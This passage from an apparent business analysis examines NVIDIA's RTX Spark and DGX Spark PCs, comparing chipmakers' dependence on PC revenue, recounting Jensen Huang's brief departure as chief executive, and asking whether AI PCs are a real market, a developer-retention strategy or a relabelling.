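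These companies depend on PCs to different degrees. Intel earned about twice as much from PC chips as from datacentres, so the shrinking PC market threatens its main business. AMD earned more from datacentres, but PC processors were still a large part of its sales. NVIDIA earned 12 times as much from datacentres as from gaming and AI PCs. It would therefore lose little revenue if RTX Spark failed, but Intel would be badly hurt if it lost many laptop customers to RTX Spark.

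Apple's revenue isn't directly comparable, because it includes the screen, the case, the storage and Apple's margin as well as the chip.

### Jensen Huang's departure and return

Jensen Huang, who had led NVIDIA into the PC market, was not its chief executive when the company published its October results. On 12 November, NVIDIA announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect, and gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive. The board appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, and began looking for a permanent successor. Huang returned on 1 December.

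The episode matters to PC buyers and software makers because Huang had promised a laptop, a desktop and a workstation for every future generation of NVIDIA's chips. The board said in November that it expected the product roadmap to continue without interruption. But NVIDIA earns 7% of its revenue from Edge Computing, so a different chief executive could drop the promise with little effect on revenue.

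### A new market, a way to keep developers, or a new label

The strongest figure for a real new market is the 42% growth in NVIDIA's Edge Computing, up from 27% in the previous quarter, while PC sales were collapsing. Gartner's finding that businesses favoured workstations and AI PCs also supports this, as does Hsiao's report that sales of Intel's AI PC chips were rising in October.

Revenue can grow from higher prices alone, without more buyers. A GB10 machine costs twice what it did a year ago, and a workstation card carries a lot of expensive memory. Edge Computing also includes consoles and cars, and revenue from cars grew 32% in the year to October 2025. Without unit sales figures for large-memory machines, it is impossible to separate new demand from higher prices.

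The size of NVIDIA's datacentre revenue is the best support for the view that these PCs exist mainly to keep developers using NVIDIA's products. One per cent of that revenue is $1.1 billion, slightly more than the increase in Edge Computing revenue from the previous quarter. A PC that leads a few developers to choose NVIDIA's datacentre chips could therefore bring NVIDIA more profit from those chips than from the PC. NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face fits the same strategy.

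The growth in NVIDIA's datacentre business is also consistent with the idea that its PCs help sell its datacentre chips. Sales to AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, while sales to the largest cloud providers rose about 71% to $60.1 billion. The largest providers design some of their own chips, whereas a smaller business usually chooses whatever its developers already know. But none of these figures shows that a DGX Spark or RTX Spark influenced a datacentre order, and businesses would be buying NVIDIA's chips even if it sold no PCs.

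Most PCs sold with the "AI" label appear to have been ordinary replacements. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were more than a fifth lower than a year earlier, although the new PCs had more capable AI hardware. This suggests that AI features didn't persuade many people to pay the higher prices, though sales might have fallen further without them. Laptops with 8 GB of memory are better evidence of weak demand for AI, since makers would be unlikely to cut memory if customers were buying PCs to run models. NVIDIA also applies the label flexibly, as its accounts now count graphics cards once listed under gaming as devices for AI.

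These interpretations can all be partly right because they apply to different machines. A $600 laptop with an NPU is an ordinary replacement PC sold under a new label, while someone who pays $6,000 for a machine with 128 GB very likely wants the memory for AI or other demanding work. The second group is probably small, but no reliable count exists.

Early sales of RTX Spark would help to settle the question, but figures are hard to find. The main evidence is ASUS's statement that demand was much higher than it had expected. NVIDIA's October quarter ended only nine days after the first machines went on sale, although PC makers would have received most of their first chips before then. Edge Computing revenue rose by $1 billion from the previous quarter. If RTX Spark accounted for the whole increase and each chip sold for $500 to $1,000, NVIDIA would have shipped one to two million chips, enough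 for about 2 to 4% of the PCs sold in a quarter. The true number is probably much lower, because workstation sales were also growing.

NVIDIA's next results will cover a full quarter of RTX Spark sales, including Christmas. They will also cover an extra week, according to secwatch.observer, and that week will raise every figure by several per cent even without new demand. NVIDIA stopped publishing a separate figure for PCs in 2026, and without one the results will not show how well RTX Spark is selling.
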